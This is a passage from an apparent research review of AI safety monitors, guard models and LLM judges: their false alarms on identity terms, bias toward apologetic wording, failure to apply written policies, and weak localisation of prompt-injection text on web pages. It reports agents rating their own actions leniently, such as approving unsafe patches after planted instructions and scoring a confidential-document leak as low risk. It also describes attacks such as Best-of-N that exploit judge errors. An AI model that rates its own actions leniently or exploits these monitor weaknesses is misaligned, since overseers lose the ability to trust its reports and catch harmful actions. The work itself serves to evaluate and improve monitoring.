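Recent guards do fairly well on XSTest, which has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports false positive rates of 4.0% for its new guard and 4.8% for the guard it was trained from. It reports a precision of 90.1% and a recall of 77.5% for Llama Guard 4, or about 17 false alarms and 45 missed violations. Llama Guard 4's low score therefore comes mostly from misses, and isn't good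 evidence that the guard reacts to alarming words.

A good XSTest score doesn't guarantee few false alarms elsewhere either. *Exstill* (2026), a developer's own comparison from November, reports XSTest scores of 89.0 to 93.0 for four public guards. On another test using harmless prompts, three of the four (gpt-oss-safeguard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard) flagged 17.8% to 29.2% of the prompts. The developer's larger guard flagged 9.8%.

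A false positive rate that rises with the number of particular words in a prompt would be stronger evidence that a guard reacts to those words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports this pattern on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injections (text planted to make a model disobey its instructions). IBM's Granite guard flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from 0% to 3.5% and Llama Guard 4's from 0% to 2.7%, but those increases represent only four and three prompts, respectively. ShieldGemma flagged none of the prompts, but a guard that rarely flags anything would get the same result.

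If alarming words make a monitor more suspicious, it should miss more harmful requests that are worded mildly. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested requests at several levels of explicitness and found that Qwen3Guard flagged only 26% of the least explicit harmful requests that a chatbot had answered. The researchers then kept the text the same and changed the guard's activations, adding the average difference between explicit and inexplicit versions of other requests. Adding half of this difference raised the flag rate to 91%, while a random change of the same size left it at 26% to 28%. A direction computed from harmless prompts alone raised it to 70%, which suggests that the guard responds to explicit wording even when the wording has nothing to do with harm. The researchers describe this as consistent with their other results but not proof of them.

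### Mentions of identity

When the cue is a word for a group of people, it is easier to see who is harmed. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters, of the kind developers use to clean training data, and three guard models on sentences from the web. All three guard models flagged sentences mentioning transgender people more often than those mentioning cisgender people, and sentences mentioning women more often than those mentioning men.

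| Guard model | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

These rates are high partly because the sample contains only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. The researchers also compared different sentences rather than inserting anything, and those sentences may differ in more than the group they mention.

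Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions. But a fixed list of sexual words, one of the four filters, flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans, so nearly all of them must contain a sexual word. The guards may have reacted to that word, or to sexual content, instead of the region. The word list also flagged 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people, so that comparison has the same problem. Swapping one identity for another within a fixed sentence would separate the two explanations.

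Two annotators also reviewed 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that the guards flagged. This figure isn't an error rate for the guards, because Stranisci and colleagues oversampled sentences on which the filters and guards disagreed, and because the annotators used a different standard. They were asked to weigh the harm of keeping a document against the harm of removing it, whereas the guards applied their developers' policies.

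In *The Wrong Kind of Right*, Deng, Feng and colleagues (2026) built 2,032 contrastive pairs in which the text explicitly supports an answer, but in one version that answer touches on a stereotype. All 25 language models sometimes failed on the stereotype version after getting its counterpart right, at rates from 4.7% to 18.9%, while the human participants never did. None of the models was tested as a monitor, but LLM judges are the same kind of general language model, so it would be surprising if they never made this error.

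### Apologies and tone in LLM judges

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested whether irrelevant features sway LLM judges that decide which of two responses is safer. They used 11 judges and 2,303 pairs of responses about topics such as misinformation and self-harm.

In the first test, a judge model compared a response with a copy that began with an apology of the kind chatbots use when refusing. The two were otherwise identical, so the right answer was a tie. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the apologetic copy's win rate was 97 percentage points higher than the original's. With GPT-4o, it was 83 points higher. Command R Plus was almost neutral, and the smaller Command R favored the original by 49 points.

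Those margins are extreme partly because the apology was the only basis for choosing between the responses. The second test was closer to normal use. The researchers took ordinary pairs of responses from two different models, added the apology to every response from one model, and measured how much that model's win rate changed. The largest shift was 15 points. Swapping the order of the two responses had a larger effect, up to 29 points. Even a 15-point shift could easily change which of two similar models a developer calls safer.

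Judges that agreed more often with people weren't necessarily less sensitive to irrelevant features. The judges matched the majority of three human annotators 62% to 71% of the time, and larger judges generally matched them more often. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that if most of the safe responses in a test set contain an apology, a judge that recognises only apologies will also agree with people.

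They also tried juries, in which several judges decide by majority vote. The best jury had three judges, chosen partly because their biases pointed in different directions, but it was still sensitive to apologies and order. Choosing judges this way requires knowing their biases in advance.

A cue can also be in the judge's instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same responses with 12 versions of the instructions. The share of responses it called harmful varied by up to 24.2 percentage points. Some versions changed how the judge should break down the task, so not all of this variation comes from irrelevant wording. Still, a developer comparing two harm rates would need to know that the judge had the same instructions for both.

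Tone can improve a judge's score for a bad reason. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) varied the politeness of instructions to judges that rate search results, which isn't a safety task. Both very polite and very rude instructions made DeepSeek stricter, and its agreement with the reference labels rose, probably because those labels were strict too. Against more lenient labels, the added strictness could have lowered its agreement.

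### Monitors that judge their own actions

Developers sometimes have an AI agent check its own work, for example by asking a coding agent whether its patch is safe to merge. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents are more lenient when they check their own work. The experiments kept the action the same and changed where it appeared in the conversation.

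In the baseline, the model saw the action in a user message in a new conversation. In the other two formats, the action appeared as the model's own output, and the model rated it either in the same response or when the user asked afterwards. Across ten models, ratings were often more favourable in these two formats, although not for every model in every setting.

The leniency also made the ratings less informative. In one experiment, models wrote patches for real software problems and rated whether they were correct, and the researchers checked the patches by running the projects' tests. The AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 when the rating came in a later turn, and 0.89 when it came in the same response as the patch. The change of format raised the ratings of broken patches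 most. In another setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch that it had written after reading a planted instruction.

Some individual changes were much larger. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Letting models reason for longer didn't consistently help.

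Telling the model that it wrote the patch hardly changed its ratings, which typically stayed within half a point on the ten-point scale. The bias appeared when the conversation implied that the model had written the patch, and it was strongest when it really had. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated another model's patches in the same formats, AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tested the monitor on a fixed set of patches from other sources would therefore see no problem, and might set a threshold that misses more than expected in use.

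Khullar and colleagues used simple scenarios, and they say it's unclear how large the effect would be in long agent sessions. Developers can avoid much of the effect by moving the action into a new conversation before asking for a rating. This takes some extra computation because the monitor can no longer reuse the agent's processing of the conversation.

### Cues that nobody tested

Inserting a cue can show only whether a monitor relies on that cue, and the result can change with the cue's wording. When Feng and colleagues increased the number of refusal sentences from three to six, GuardReasoner-1B's failure rate rose from 21.7% to 28.1%, while WildGuard-7B's barely changed. Testers can also guess wrong about which cues matter. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant expected judges to favor longer responses, but rewording a response to make it longer shifted win rates by less than 2.5 points. They also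 added fake sources to responses, because safe responses often cite sources, but several judges chose the responses with fake sources less often.

The judges in these safety experiments are also older than the strongest models of late 2026. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found no consistent advantage for larger judges, although Feng and colleagues' results might suggest that larger models will be less vulnerable. A developer using a newer model would have to repeat the tests.

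Human labels can expose errors without anyone having to guess which cue caused them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected responses that four chatbots gave to harmful requests, most of them produced under attacks designed to get past the chatbots' safety training. The researchers ran an automated judge on the responses, then had people label 6,642 of those it called harmful. People agreed with the judge on 1,437 of them, or 22%.

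Four other judges did little better on a subset balanced between harmful and harmless responses, where their accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. Changing the threshold wouldn't have fixed this. On one chatbot's responses, the judge JailJudge had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack (0.5 is chance).

These numbers are for hard cases. The researchers labelled only responses that the first judge had flagged, so they left out harmful responses that it missed. They also left out most of the clear refusals, which any competent judge would get right, so the judges' accuracy on all the chatbots' responses could be much higher than 50%.

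However, attacks can find those hard cases. The Best-of-N attack sends a chatbot thousands of randomly altered versions of a request and succeeds if a judge labels any response harmful. With that many attempts, it's likely to produce a harmless response that triggers the judge, even though nobody knows what the trigger is. In one comparison, Best-of-N looked like the most successful attack, but it was the least successful after the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms.

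Asking more judges wouldn't reliably expose such errors. On some types of request, the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. Human labels revealed the mistakes but not which features of the responses had caused them, so a developer would still have to guess which cue to test.

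## Tests of whether monitors apply the written rule

Testers can edit the policy and leave the post unchanged, so they don't have to guess which cue a monitor relies on. If they delete rule 2, the post about Martin Hale breaks no rule, and a monitor that applies the written policy should let it through. This test works only on monitors that take a policy as input. Testers can also check which rules a monitor names, but this catches only the misfiling monitor, not the shortcut monitor.

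### Removing the rule that the text breaks

*LPG* edited policies from DynaBench, a benchmark with an average of 13.8 rules per example. It took examples that broke at least one rule and deleted only the broken rules from the policy, which changed the correct verdict from unsafe to safe. It then measured how often each model's verdict also changed to safe.

| Model | Verdicts that changed to safe |
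|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, a general language model | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning before it answers | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B, a guard model for policies that users write | 36% |

DynaGuard-8B, the only specialised guard model, did worst. The researchers conclude that training it as a guard weakened its ability to reason about policies, but this comparison can't show that, because DynaGuard-8B is twice the size of the other two models and they didn't compare it with the model its developers started from.

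The percentages may also cover different examples for each model. The accuracy and F1 scores in *LPG* imply that, with the full policy, Qwen3-4B correctly flagged only about 7% of all examples, compared with 18% for DynaGuard-8B and 21% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B. *LPG* doesn't specify whether the test included only examples that a model had flagged. If it did, the test may have been easier for Qwen3-4B because it covered only a few obvious violations. If it also included examples that a model had called safe all along, it would favour models that rarely flag anything.

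The same problem affects accuracy. The researchers made a harder version of DynaBench by shuffling the rules in half of the examples and deleting the violated rules from 30% of the unsafe examples. DynaGuard-4B's accuracy fell from 71.8% to 59.5%, as one would expect of a model that doesn't follow the rules closely. But Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 56.9% to 63.1%, probably because deleting rules turned some unsafe examples into safe ones, which a model that calls nearly everything safe gets right without using the policy. Testers should therefore report recall on the unedited violations alongside the share of verdicts that change.

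### Could the remaining flags be justified?

A monitor that keeps flagging a text after the rule against it is removed may be right to do so. The text might still be harmful in a way that none of the remaining rules covers, and some developers would want a guard model to flag it. On this reading, the flags DynaGuard still raises show that it applies a broader standard than the policy, and they should not be counted as errors in the test.

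Two findings make general harm less likely as a full explanation for the flags. When the researchers deleted the entire policy, the F1 of all three models fell below 6%, because they mostly answered "safe". If general harm had been enough for a flag, many of the flags should have remained. Many of DynaBench's rules also have little to do with harm. Zhang and colleagues cite "Never use emojis" and a requirement to thank the customer when signing off.

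However, a model with no policy may answer "safe" because it has nothing to enforce, whereas a dozen remaining rules give it a reason to look for violations. One of those rules might also cover the text, in which case more than one rule supported the original verdict. DynaGuard also trained on DynaBench, so it may have learned a shortcut in the full sense, recognizing what a typical violation there looks like regardless of the policy.

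Asking the monitor to cite the rule that the text breaks would help to separate these explanations. If it cites one of the remaining rules, a person can check whether that rule applies. If it cites the deleted rule, it is probably relying on its training. On the forum, the misfiling monitor would keep flagging the tenant's post after rule 2 was deleted, but it would cite the rule on threats, so a person could see the error. The test in *LPG* recorded only verdicts.

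### Changing the order of the rules

If no rule refers to another, the order of the rules shouldn't affect the verdict. This was tested on GuardSet-X, a benchmark in which a single rule determines each example's label, by reordering the rules and checking whether the verdicts stayed the same.

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, reordered | Examples with a consistent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
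| Qwen3-4B | 75.60% | 72.83% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 77.25% | 77.68% | 89.1% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.70% | 67.07% | 65.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.65% | 74.23% | 86.7% |

DynaGuard-8B was the most accurate of the four models when the rules were in their original order, but it fell behind the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B when the order changed. A developer choosing between the two on the original test would have picked DynaGuard-8B, even though its advantage depended on the order of the rules.

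Accuracy alone doesn't show how much the order matters. The reasoning model's verdict was inconsistent on 11% of the examples, but its accuracy hardly changed because corrections and new errors cancelled out. GuardReasoner-3B, a guard that writes out its reasoning, gained 6.4 points in accuracy, although its verdict was inconsistent on a third of the examples. This gain is no more reassuring than DynaGuard's loss, because in both cases something irrelevant to the rules affected the verdict.

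*LPG* also treats the large standard deviations of the consistency scores as evidence that verdicts change arbitrarily. The standard deviations add no evidence beyond the averages, because any yes-or-no measure that averages 79.6% has a standard deviation of about 40 points.

### Policies that contradict what a judge has learned

If a test only deletes a rule, the monitor has to infer that the content is now allowed. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, instead stated the policy change explicitly. They tested 13 judges, including three specialised safety models, on prompts that people had labelled by type of harm and severity. The labels let them work out the correct verdict under any policy built from the same categories.

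The base policy covered five categories, including self-harm and sexual content, and generally allowed neutral information about them. Under one variant, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. A stricter variant treated any mention of any of the five categories as unsafe, so a judge should flag "Where can I find resources on self-harm?"

On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, the variants should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5% on average. When the researchers removed the policy from the prompt, the judges' accuracy under the base policy changed by no more than about two points. A developer who tested a judge only on the base policy could therefore see good agreement with human labels and wrongly conclude that the judge was applying the policy.

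The judges could follow definitions in other cases. When a policy defined only mentions of ball sports as unsafe, most judges were more than 95% accurate on texts about sports and other harmless topics. Explanations of unfamiliar slang also raised their average F1 by 0.06 on prompts about recent events and expressions. The judges seem to have difficulty mainly when a policy conflicts with what they have learned to call unsafe.

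Alloula and colleagues then applied the ball-sports policy to the multilingual prompts, none of which mentioned sport, so the right verdict was always "safe". Most judges answered correctly, but the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, were wrong on 15% to 45% of the truly harmful prompts. The general-harm explanation fits these errors well, because the written policy gave no reason to flag anything.

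Alloula and colleagues suggest that specialised safety judges may be deliberately robust to changes in their instructions. If one sentence in the instructions can make a judge classify self-harm content as safe, anyone who can edit the instructions can turn off that protection. However, this robustness also means that a developer with a legitimate but unusual policy gets verdicts based on someone else's policy.

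Replacing the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with two numbered categories more than doubled how often the judges changed their verdicts. The word "unsafe" seems to tie the task to the standard a judge learned in training. However, a changed verdict can still be wrong. Under the two variants, the numbered categories improved balanced accuracy in eight of ten comparisons, in one case from 57.5% to 68.1%. In one of the other two, balanced accuracy fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, which is no better than guessing.

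The judges had to answer without explaining their answers, which may have made them look less adaptable than they are. Qwen3-4B followed deleted rules more often when it reasoned first. Alloula and colleagues also cite a partly contrary study by Weng, Feng and Xie, in which some of the four judges adapted when a strict policy became lenient.

Evidence from real posts is also mixed. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* reports that adding Bluesky's detailed rules to short descriptions of its labels roughly halved how often general models flagged posts and brought their verdicts closer to those of human annotators. But Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, adapted poorly. On a random sample of posts, its F1 was 0.14 with its own policy and 0.24 with Bluesky's, compared with 0.44 for Llama 4 Scout, the general model it came from. Llama Guard 4 is also much smaller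 than Scout, so its safety training may not be the only cause of its lower score.

### Asking for every broken rule

SafePyramid, a benchmark from Zhang and colleagues, requires a monitor to name all the rules that a conversation breaks. It has 1,000 conversations between users and a chatbot, in ten areas such as privacy and fraud. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, and the 3,000 policies contain 61,699 distinct rules.

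| Level | What the policy contains | Average rules | Average broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Rules that apply independently, including distractors | 16.1 | 5.5 |
| L1 | The same rules, plus exceptions and conditions | 28.7 | 6.3 |
| L2 | Rules of all these kinds, rewritten in the terms of an invented framework | 33.0 | 6.8 |

An exception can waive a rule that a text would otherwise break, such as by letting members of the forum post an address if they are reporting a fire there. A condition can make a rule stricter, such as by forbidding even a street name when the post complains about someone. At L2, the policy bases its rules on fictional concepts that it defines, so a model can't rely on what it already considers harmful. This addresses the problem that Alloula and colleagues found, although real policies seldom use fictional concepts.

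For each conversation i, let Gᵢ be the set of rules in the answer key and Pᵢ the set that the monitor names. FPᵢ is the number of rules it names wrongly, and FNᵢ is the number it misses. Over N conversations,

exact match = (number of conversations where Pᵢ = Gᵢ) ÷ N

rule disagreement = Σ(FPᵢ + FNᵢ) ÷ Σ|Pᵢ ∪ Gᵢ|,

where |Pᵢ ∪ Gᵢ| is the number of rules that appear in either set. Both measures leave out cases that the model refuses to judge.

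A third measure, the rule matching rate, gives partial credit. At a threshold τ, a conversation counts as a match if neither FPᵢ nor FNᵢ exceeds (1 − τ) × |Gᵢ|. The rate is the share of conversations that match, averaged over thresholds of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.

In one of the benchmark's conversations, a user wants to store voice recordings from people's homes without asking for consent each time, and the chatbot helps to design the database. The L0 policy has 17 rules, and the conversation breaks rules 3, 4, 8, 9, 12 and 17. Rule 1, against methods for re-identifying anonymised voice data, is a distractor. Four hypothetical monitors would score as follows on this conversation:

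| Rules named | Exact match | Rule matching | Rule disagreement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 8, 9, 12, 17 | yes | 100% | 0% | correct |
| 1, 3, 4, 8, 9, 12 | no | 50% | 2/7, or 29% | correct |
| 3 | no | 0% | 5/6, or 83% | correct |
| 1 | no | 0% | 7/7, or 100% | correct |

The second monitor misses rule 17 and wrongly adds rule 1. It gets half credit because, with six broken rules, two of the four thresholds (0.7 and 0.8) each allow one missed rule and one wrongly added rule, while the other two allow no mistakes. The last monitor reaches the right verdict for an entirely wrong reason, since it names only the distractor.

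Because the conversations break about six rules on average, a monitor that always answered "unsafe" would have nearly perfect accuracy on the safe/unsafe verdict. SafePyramid therefore provides little evidence about false alarms on harmless conversations, which a developer would need to test separately.

### How well models name the rules

Zhang and colleagues gave ten leading general models and two guard models the full policies. These are some of the exact-match scores:

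| Model | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0% | 30.2% | 13.1% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

GPT-5.5 had the highest average rule matching rate, although Claude Opus 4.7 did better on exact match at L0 and L2. The benchmark dates from June 2026, so newer models may score higher.

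Exact match is a strict measure, since one mistake among 16 to 33 rules makes the whole case count as wrong. The disagreement rates better show how often GPT-5.5 went wrong. They imply about 0.6 mistakes per conversation at L0, one at L1, and two to three at L2. The error rate per rule is therefore about 4% at L0 and L1 and 6% to 9% at L2.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the drop from L0 to L1 as evidence that exceptions and conditions are hard. For GPT-5.5, the longer list of rules could explain most of the drop, because its error rate per rule barely changed. Exceptions may still be hard, because L1 has almost 13 more rules than L0 but less than one more broken rule. Many of the added rules may be easy to dismiss, which could hide a higher error rate on the difficult ones. The rise at L2 is harder to attribute to length.

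Labeling mistakes also lower exact match. Language models wrote the conversations and policies, and three models voted on each label. Experts reviewed random samples and agreed with over 90% of the results. If 2% of the labels were wrong and the errors were spread evenly, 28% of the L0 cases and almost half of the L2 cases would contain at least one wrong label. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how well trained people do on the task, so nobody knows how close to 100% a careful moderator would get.

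### Judging one rule at a time

Zhang and colleagues also asked models about each rule separately and combined the answers. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B's average rule matching rate rose from 23.6% to 52.4%, and its exact match at L1 rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. GPT-5.5's average rule matching rate rose only from 54.2% to 55.5%, and its exact match at L0 fell from 54.0% to 47.8%.

The guard model evidently could apply many rules individually that it failed to apply when given the whole policy. But this version of the test also organised the relevant parts of the policy, so some of the gain probably came from the model not having to work out which exceptions belonged to which rule. A company wanting the same benefit would have to organise its policy that way and pay for many more model calls.

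Not every guard did well when asked separate questions. DynaGuard-8B's average rule matching rate was only 6.5%, and it had no exact matches at L1. This fits its poor result when researchers deleted the violated rule, since both tests require a monitor to tell rules apart.

More reasoning helped GPT-5.5 with the harder policies. Its highest reasoning setting raised rule matching by 14.5 points at L2 and 5.5 points at L1 compared with the lowest setting tested, but made little difference at L0.

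### Matching words instead of applying rules

Most errors at L0 involved rules that the conversation gave enough evidence to decide, not distractors. Zhang and colleagues examined individual failures and found that models often matched a keyword in the conversation to a word in the rule without checking who had said it, whether they had denied it, or what the rule covered. For example, GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim as the chatbot's own view when the chatbot had attributed it to someone else or rejected it.

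On the forum, a monitor with this fault might read "my landlord said he'd break my door down" and report the tenant for making a threat. The monitor would be reacting to a relevant part of the post and citing a rule on the right subject, so a moderator reading quickly might accept the flag.

Models made a similar error with exceptions at L1. A model would apply an exception because a phrase resembled its condition, even though other details in the conversation ruled it out. The model could then excuse a real violation, and a safe-or-unsafe verdict would hide this mistake if the conversation also broke another rule. At L2, GPT-5.5 sometimes listed a conditional rule as broken when it should have used that rule to decide whether another rule was broken. It had handled the same kind of condition correctly at L1, where the policy had no invented terms.

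These examples come from an analysis of selected cases, so they show how the errors happen but not how common each kind is. They do suggest a test that takes little work. A developer could take a sentence that breaks a rule, write versions in which the speaker quotes or rejects that sentence, and check whether the monitor still cites the rule.

### When nobody checks the named rule

SafePyramid has an answer key for rules. Other studies use a judge's output on which rule applied as data. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) did this in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, which develops a way to correct a safety classifier's verdicts to suit a new policy. GPT-5-Nano produced their reference labels. For each prompt and response, it output a verdict and the rule behind it, the latter in a field called "rule_fired".

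The policy had two tests. One covered harmful content. The other, which the researchers called the added clause, covered responses that agreed to help with a harmful request, even if they contained nothing explicitly harmful. GPT-5-Nano's verdicts matched human labels on 91.9% of 16,422 items in one dataset and 93.0% of 11,708 in another. After correcting for chance agreement, the scores were 0.838 and 0.766.

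Those figures cover only the choice between safe and unsafe. If GPT-5-Nano had swapped the two rules' names on every unsafe item, its agreement with the human labels would not have changed.

Some of the study's results depend on which rule GPT-5-Nano named for each item. Sandoval and Topcu counted an item under the added clause whenever "rule_fired" named that clause. On the first dataset, two classifiers that weren't trained on the clause had a detection rate about 12 percentage points lower for violations of it than for violations of the rules they had learned. The correction method brought each classifier to within 1.8 points of its level on the learned rules. If GPT-5-Nano often assigned items to the wrong rule, both the original gap and the improvement could be wrong. Responses that agree to help and also contain harmful content are an obvious source of such errors, because either rule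 could justify the verdict.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the field is useful. WildGuard, a third classifier trained to catch such agreements, already caught 91% of the items under the added clause. That is roughly what one would expect if GPT-5-Nano usually named the right rule, but it doesn't measure how often GPT-5-Nano did so. The study's main result, that the method brings verdicts closer to the policy overall, doesn't use the field.

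To validate "rule_fired", people would need to read a sample of the flagged items without seeing GPT-5-Nano's answers and record every rule each item breaks. The sample should include enough items for each rule to show whether GPT-5-Nano confuses one rule with another, since it could mislabel a rare rule most of the time without much effect on overall agreement.

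## Tests of whether monitors point to the right evidence

The misquoting monitor names the right rule for the tenant's post but quotes the wrong sentence, the one about the heating. A test that checks only the named rule would miss this error. Catching it requires an answer key that marks where the violation is. Lee and Choi (2026) built such a key for web pages in *Beyond the Verdict*, and also tested whether a monitor's verdict depends on the text it points to.

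Their monitors protect AI agents that browse the web for a user. An attacker can put text on a page, such as a fake system notice, to divert the agent from its task. The monitor receives the user's instruction and a screenshot of the page, and checks whether any of the text would divert the agent. If so, it quotes the text and draws a box around it. Whether text counts as an attack depends on the user's instruction. "Cancel the booking" would divert an agent that is comparing hotel prices, but not one that the user has told to cancel.

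### Attacks with a known location

Lee and Choi's benchmark, Mind2Web-Injection, starts from 2,092 screenshots of real shopping, travel and entertainment sites. Language models wrote up to five harmless instructions for each page. For each instruction, they also wrote three short texts in a matching style: one that diverts the agent, one that fits the instruction, and one that is unrelated to it. A program then drew one of the three onto the screenshot and recorded the exact box it occupied, so nobody had to mark the evidence by hand. The benchmark contains 9,954 instruction-screenshot pairs, 62% of which are attacks.

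Each of 6,168 attacks has a harmless version with the same page and instruction, in which text that fits the instruction replaces the attack in the same place and style. Unlike deleting a sentence, this keeps the page looking the same, so a monitor that reacts only to the look of injected text will flag both versions.

### Scoring detection and location together

To compare the monitor's box with the true one, Lee and Choi divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. They count the attack as located if the result is at least 0.3, which two boxes of equal size reach when they share about 46% of their area. Localisation accuracy is the share of correctly flagged attacks that the monitor also locates. Then

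Evidence-Aligned Detection = recall × localisation accuracy,

which is the share of all attacks that the monitor both flags and locates. For two of the six models they tested, 1,000 attacks would work out as follows:

| | Qwen3-VL-8B | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.752 | 0.751 |
| Attacks flagged | 541 | 403 |
| Share of those located | 78.8% | 11.7% |
| Attacks flagged and located | 426 | 47 |

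The average precision of the two models differs by 0.001, but their Evidence-Aligned Detection differs ninefold (0.426 and 0.047).

Part of the gap arises because Llama-4-Scout flags fewer attacks than Qwen3-VL-8B, which is separate from whether it finds the right evidence. Recall is based on each model's verdict, whereas average precision is based on a score from 0 to 100 that the model gives the page. If Llama-4-Scout had flagged as many attacks and located the same share, the gap would still be almost sevenfold. Neither model is an especially good detector, since ranking the pages at random would give an average precision of 0.62.

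### Quoting the right text and boxing the wrong place

The ninefold gap comes mostly from how well the two models draw boxes, rather than from what they noticed. When Llama-4-Scout correctly flagged an attack, it quoted the right text 91.3% of the time, compared with 98.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B. If quotations were scored instead of boxes, Llama-4-Scout would get about 368 of the 1,000 attacks right and Qwen3-VL-8B about 531, a gap of 1.4 times. I would therefore not treat a misplaced box alone as a sign that a monitor was right for the wrong reason, though it's still a defect if a reviewer sees only the highlighted region.

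Lee and Choi designed ReadGate to separate the two problems. It draws the model's box on the screenshot and asks the same model to transcribe the text inside, without showing it the earlier quotation. If the transcription matches the quotation, ReadGate keeps the box. Otherwise, it has the model choose among numbered strips of the page, then rebuilds the box by matching the quotation to text found there. In either case, it leaves the verdict unchanged. With a stricter overlap threshold of 0.5, ReadGate raised Llama-4-Scout's localisation accuracy from 3.8% to 32.7%, but GPT-5.6-luna's only from 69.7% to 71.7%.

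In an earlier version, the model was prompted to judge whether the quoted text was inside the box. Its answer was yes for many boxes that were plainly wrong, so using a monitor to check its own evidence may be unreliable.

ReadGate can't help a model that quotes the wrong text. Gemma-3-27B located only 2.8% of the attacks it flagged, though it quoted the right text in 42.5% of them. About three-quarters of its false alarms were about ordinary parts of the page, so it really does fail to identify the evidence.

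The scoring program can also make monitors look worse than they are. Some models give a box's position in pixels and others use a fixed scale. Before Lee and Choi corrected for this, almost every model's average overlap was below 0.01. Without the correction, they would have concluded that none of the models could locate anything.

### Locating the evidence without depending on it

A monitor can point to the attack and still base its verdict on something else. Lee and Choi tested for this with two counterfactual scores. Both take the attacks that a monitor correctly flagged and measure how often its verdict changes to harmless when it should.

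For the instruction-side score, the model judged the quoted text without the screenshot, against a new instruction written to ask for exactly what that text commands. For the image-side score, the instruction stayed the same and a harmless twin replaced the attack.

| Model | Attacks located, of those flagged | Verdict changes with the instruction | Verdict changes with the twin |
|---|---|---|---|
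| GPT-5.6-luna | 88.6% | 99.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 94.0% | 58.7% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.8% | 55.2% | 60.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 47.6% | 89.8% | 46.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.8% | 52.9% | 22.9% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 11.7% | 29.9% | 65.5% |

Qwen3-VL-32B was the best at locating attacks, but it still called the quoted text a diversion in 41.3% of cases where the user had asked for what the text said. Gemma-4-31B drew inaccurate boxes around attacks, though its verdicts usually followed the user's instruction. Location and verdict accuracy therefore need to be measured separately.

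In 97% of its false alarms, Qwen3-VL-32B quoted the harmless text that the program had added to the page. This suggests that it treated the added text as suspicious without checking it against the instruction.

GPT-5.6-luna met all three requirements for about half of all attacks: it flagged the attack, located it and then let the twin through. Qwen3-VL-32B did so for just under a third, and Llama-4-Scout for 3%. Some flagged twins may be ordinary false alarms rather than evidence that the monitor ignored the attack. GPT-5.6-luna kept flagging 20% of the twins in this test, but it also flagged 11% of the benchmark's other harmless pages.

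A second intervention, CmdCompare, has the model compare suspicious text with the instruction explicitly. The model first quotes the suspicious text without seeing the instruction, then reduces the quotation to a single command. Finally, it decides whether following that command instead of the instruction would depart from what the user asked. This raised Llama-4-Scout's instruction-side score from 29.9% to 91.2%, so the model could make the comparison but hadn't been making it reliably. Gemma-3-27B's score fell from 52.9% to 27.0%, as expected of a model that often passes on the wrong quotation.

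CmdCompare improved the image-side score much less. The score clearly improved only for Gemma-4-31B, from 46.3% to 79.9%, and 27 of those 79.9 points came from twins in which the first step found nothing to quote, so no comparison took place. The monitor let those twins through because they didn't look like attacks, regardless of the instruction.

Lee and Choi list several limits of their study. They drew the attacks onto screenshots instead of adding them to the code of working pages. Models built the whole dataset, and people checked only some of the labels. The instruction-side test is indirect because it uses the model's own quotation and leaves out the page. All six monitors were general models, so the results don't show how dedicated guard models would do.

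### Evidence from dedicated guard models

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on prompts, written reasoning and final responses. Three language models labelled each text and copied out passages to support their labels. The researchers kept a passage only if it appeared word for word in the text and the model that copied it had chosen the majority label.

The best guard for prompts, PolyGuard-8B, had an F1 of 91.2% on the verdict. Only four of the 18 guards explain their verdicts, and Wu and colleagues compared the words in those explanations with the words in the marked passages. For one text, the score is

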